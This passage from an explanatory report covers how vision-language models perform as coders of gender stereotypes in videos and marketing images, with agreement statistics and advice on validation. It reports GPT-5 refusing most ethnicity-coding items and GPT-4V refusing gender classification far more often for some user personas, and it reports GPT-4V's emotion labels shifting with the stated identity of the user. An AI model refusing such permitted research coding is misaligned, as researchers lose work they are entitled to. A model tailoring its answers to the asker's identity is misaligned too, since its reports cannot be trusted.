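The thesis uses quadratically weighted kappa, which suits ordered scales. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. For each item, the table separates what a coder can see from what a coder has to judge.

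| Item and scale | Visible fact | Judgement | Model against psychologists | People coding magazine covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 0–5 | How much of the body is covered | Whether a garment emphasises part of the body | 0.787 | 0.891 |
| Touch, 0–3 | Which part of the body someone touches | Whether the contact is deliberate | 0.626 | 0.726 |
| Pose, 0–3 | How the body is positioned | Whether the pose is meant to emphasise intimate regions | 0.601 | 0.831 |

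The model did best on clothing, where most of the answer is visible, and fell furthest below human coders on pose, where the coder has to infer an intention. Giving the model more frames improved its scores for touch and pose but not for clothing, so some of the errors probably came from missing a brief movement rather than from poor judgement.

A model can also make many small errors and still get these scores. In an earlier test, the same model chose exactly the same level as the psychologists for 62% of the videos on clothing, 64% on touch and 50% on pose. These percentages are imprecise because the test used only 50 videos. The 95% confidence interval for touch, for example, is roughly 50% to 76%.

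Gorni Silvestrini left out the other seven items partly because the model handled some of them unreliably. Several, such as mouth expression, are also hard for people to define. The published scores therefore cover an easier part of the codebook. The thesis cites a study of short videos about depression with a similar pattern. Models reached a weighted kappa of about 0.9 on features such as whether someone was crying, but about 0.3 on the emotional tone of a scene.

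Gorni Silvestrini replaced informal codebook terms such as "private areas" with "anatomically intimate regions", added an example of step-by-step reasoning, and moved the general instructions into a separate part of the prompt. These changes raised agreement on pose from 0.318 to 0.598 and on touch from 0.361 to 0.626. The model always chose the most probable next word, so with either prompt it gave the same answer each time it received the same input.

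The final scores are probably somewhat too high, because the thesis used the same 50 videos to choose the settings, improve the prompt and measure the result. The human comparison is also indirect, because it comes from an earlier study of magazine covers rather than videos. The agreement between the two Padua psychologists before their discussion would have been a better comparison.

Gorni Silvestrini then ran the model on 17,889 videos from Italy, the United States and South Korea. Female creators scored higher than male creators on all three items in all three countries. The difference was largest for clothing, where gender explained about 8% of the variation between creators. Psychologists had recorded the creators' gender by hand, which avoids one common source of error. But the thesis doesn't report the model's errors separately for women and men, so unequal errors could account for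 part of the difference.

As further support, the thesis reports that words such as "hip" and "cropped" were more common in the model's own descriptions of high-scoring videos. This is weak evidence, because the same model wrote the descriptions and gave the scores. If the model focused more on women's bodies than on men's, that would affect both the descriptions and the scores.

The model also missed context. It gave one video the maximum score on all three items because the video contained nudity, intimate touch and a suggestive pose. According to Gorni Silvestrini, the model applied the rules correctly but misread the scene. The video resembles the hard negatives in the film datasets, and better recognition of bodies wouldn't have prevented the error.

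### Emotion and the person asking

An older study, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), separates a mostly visible cue from one that needs more interpretation. It compared GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, with trained researchers on 87 images of single faces from YouTube and TikTok videos about vaccines and climate change.

GPT-4V correctly identified the perceived gender of 96% of the women and 97% of the men. On emotion, it recognized 76% of the happy faces and 83% of the neutral ones, but none of the angry, sad or fearful ones. The published recall figures suggest that there were only about a dozen angry faces and even fewer sad or fearful ones, so the zeros are less conclusive than they look. They were still a good reason not to rely on this model to study whether pictures show women as cheerful and men as stern.

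Luo and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on who was asking. They gave GPT-4V 630 face images under 21 conditions. One prompt included no information about the user, and the other 20 identified the user by race and gender, for example as a White man.

Without a persona, the model labelled 13% of the images of women "happy" and 29% "neutral". With the White male persona, it labelled 59% "happy" and 28% "neutral". Without a persona, the model gave one of the listed emotions for only about half the images, so part of the increase in "happy" labels may come from fewer refusals. But fewer refusals can't easily explain why "happy" became so much more common while "neutral" barely changed.

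GPT-4V declined to classify gender in 56% of the images when the user persona was a White transgender person. It refused much less often for male and female personas.

The prompts with personas used the phrase "my response is" to ask the model to complete the user's own answer, so the model may have been predicting what such a person would say instead of describing the face. Telling a model to act as an expert in gender studies could cause the same problem, because the model may imitate what it associates with such experts instead of applying the codebook.

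### What is visible and what people perceive

*Language of images* (Witte, Heitmann and colleagues, January 2026) compared GPT-5 and Microsoft's Phi-4 with conventional image classifiers on 18 collections of marketing images. It divided the tasks into what is visible, who is visible and how people perceive the image. The language models needed no extra training, while the classifiers learned from 200 or 1,000 labelled images in each collection.

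The table compares GPT-5 with ConvNeXt, the best classifier. The figures are their leads in accuracy over VGG, an older classifier, in percentage points.

| Task | Training images for the classifiers | GPT-5 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is visible | 200 | 32.8 | 19.6 |
| What is visible | 1,000 | 21.2 | 20.5 |
| How people perceive the image | 200 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| How people perceive the image | 1,000 | 5.2 | 9.2 |

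GPT-5 did especially well at recognising visible content such as products and brand logos. With 1,000 labelled images, ConvNeXt overtook it on perception, which included emotion, image quality and attractiveness. General knowledge seems to be enough to identify a shoe, but a classifier trained on people's answers can learn more about how they react to an image.

None of the 18 collections dealt with stereotypes, so the results are only a rough guide to a stereotype codebook. They do suggest that human labels could help train a detector as well as test one.

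Both language models did badly at coding who was visible. GPT-5 refused to answer for more than 90% of the images in the ethnicity collection, and both models were inaccurate on gender. Witte and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that companies build into their models. GPT-4V's near-perfect results in 2024 fit that explanation, although the images were different. Switching to a newer model may therefore not improve every part of an audit's coding.

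*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports a similar division for AI-generated images. Ratings by two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, correlated strongly with human ratings (0.84) for bias involving race, gender, profession or age, which the benchmark classes as visually legible. For other types of bias, the correlations were 0.51 for Qwen3-VL and 0.60 for Gemma 4.

Even in the easier group, the models could badly misjudge individual pictures. One picture, intended to contradict a gender stereotype, came from a prompt about a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. People rated it 0.42 on average, and both models rated it 4.00.

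### Two million television advertisements

Researchers can also measure stereotypes on a large scale without having a model judge whether content is stereotypical. Clément Bellet and Martina Pocchiari studied over two million television advertisements aired in the United States between 2010 and 2020. Their method analyzes text rather than images, according to Universitat Ramon Llull's page about the project.

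According to Erasmus School of Economics' *Men are most stereotypically depicted in TV advertisements compared to women*, researchers asked a large sample of Americans which gender they associated with items and settings, including clothes, body parts and kitchen appliances. They combined the answers with data on the advertisements to calculate how gendered each advertisement would seem. For example, if most people associate pickup trucks with men, an advertisement is gender-typical if it shows a man with a pickup truck, but not if it shows a woman with one.

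The survey has a clear advantage over a list of stereotypes written by the researchers, because it measures what the public associates with each gender. It validates those associations but not the scores for whole advertisements. To validate the scores, the researchers would need people to watch and judge a sample of advertisements without seeing how they were scored. Neither the school's summary nor the abstract of *Gender Representation and Beliefs About Gender* (Bellet, 2026) gives figures for such a check.

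Women appeared as often as men or slightly more often, but men were stereotyped about twice as often as women, typically through sport, vehicles and formal clothing. Women also appeared in stereotypical settings, but they sometimes appeared with cars or technology, while men rarely appeared outside conventionally masculine settings. The pattern was stable over the decade, apart from a slight decline in stereotyping after 2017.

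The portrayals matched people's beliefs about who uses a product better than they matched actual use. For example, most people thought mainly women bought tea and cleaning wipes, but men bought them more often, according to the purchase data. People who work in marketing had the least accurate beliefs.

The result for men doesn't contradict Mager and Helgeson's finding that magazine advertisements more often put women in subordinate poses. Bellet and Pocchiari measured what people appear with, not how they stand or who is in charge. If a woman drives a car while a man gives her directions, the car makes her portrayal counter-stereotypical, but Goffman might have classed the man's role as function ranking. A text-based measure could detect his role only if the text mentioned the directions.

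### Validating a model as a coder

Witte and colleagues recommend testing a model on 100 to 250 hand-labelled images. They suggest using the model if kappa is above 0.6, and interpreting its results cautiously if kappa is between 0.4 and 0.6. Testing a model this way is much better than no check, but a fixed threshold doesn't suit every item in a stereotype codebook.

Agreement between people is a better benchmark. Suppose that two trained coders reach a kappa of 0.55 on function ranking, and the model reaches 0.53 with each of them. The model fails the 0.6 test, but it agrees with each coder almost as well as they agree with each other. If the coders reach 0.90 on clothing and the model reaches 0.65, it passes the test but is clearly worse than a person. Researchers should report both figures for every item instead of averaging across items. In the videos studied by De Grazia and colleagues,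 for example, the human labels for stereotypes and objectification correlated only weakly (0.22), so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

The human coders need to work separately and without seeing the model's answers. A coder who reads a plausible explanation from the model may accept it, which would make the model look better than it is. The coders can discuss their disagreements afterwards, but the researchers should keep the original answers, because the consensus doesn't show how hard each item was to code.

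The final test also has to use new images. Researchers can improve the codebook and prompt on one set, then run the finished version once on another. They should repeat the same prompt to measure random variation, and try several reasonable wordings to see whether the result depends on a particular phrase, as it did for pose in the Padua thesis.

An evaluation should report misses and false alarms separately for women and men, because a good overall kappa can hide a biased comparison between them. For example, a test set might contain 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, with people finding licensed withdrawal in 30 of each.

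| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with withdrawal | 30 | 30 |
| Found by the model | 27 | 15 |
| Missed | 3 | 15 |
| False alarms | 7 | 2 |
| Total the model reports | 34 | 17 |

The model's kappa against the human labels is about 0.66, above the 0.6 threshold. But it applies the withdrawal label to women twice as often as to men when the true rates are equal, mainly because it misses half of the men's cases.

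Checking only the pictures a model flags, as in the ASA's alcohol trial, can't show how many cases it missed. Suppose a model flags 400 of 10,000 pictures and reviewers confirm that 300 of them are biased, a precision of 75%. The reviewers then check a random 200 of the 9,600 unflagged pictures and find that six (3%) are biased. At that rate, the model missed about 288 biased pictures and found only about 51% of the total (300 of 588), though six cases are too few for a precise estimate.
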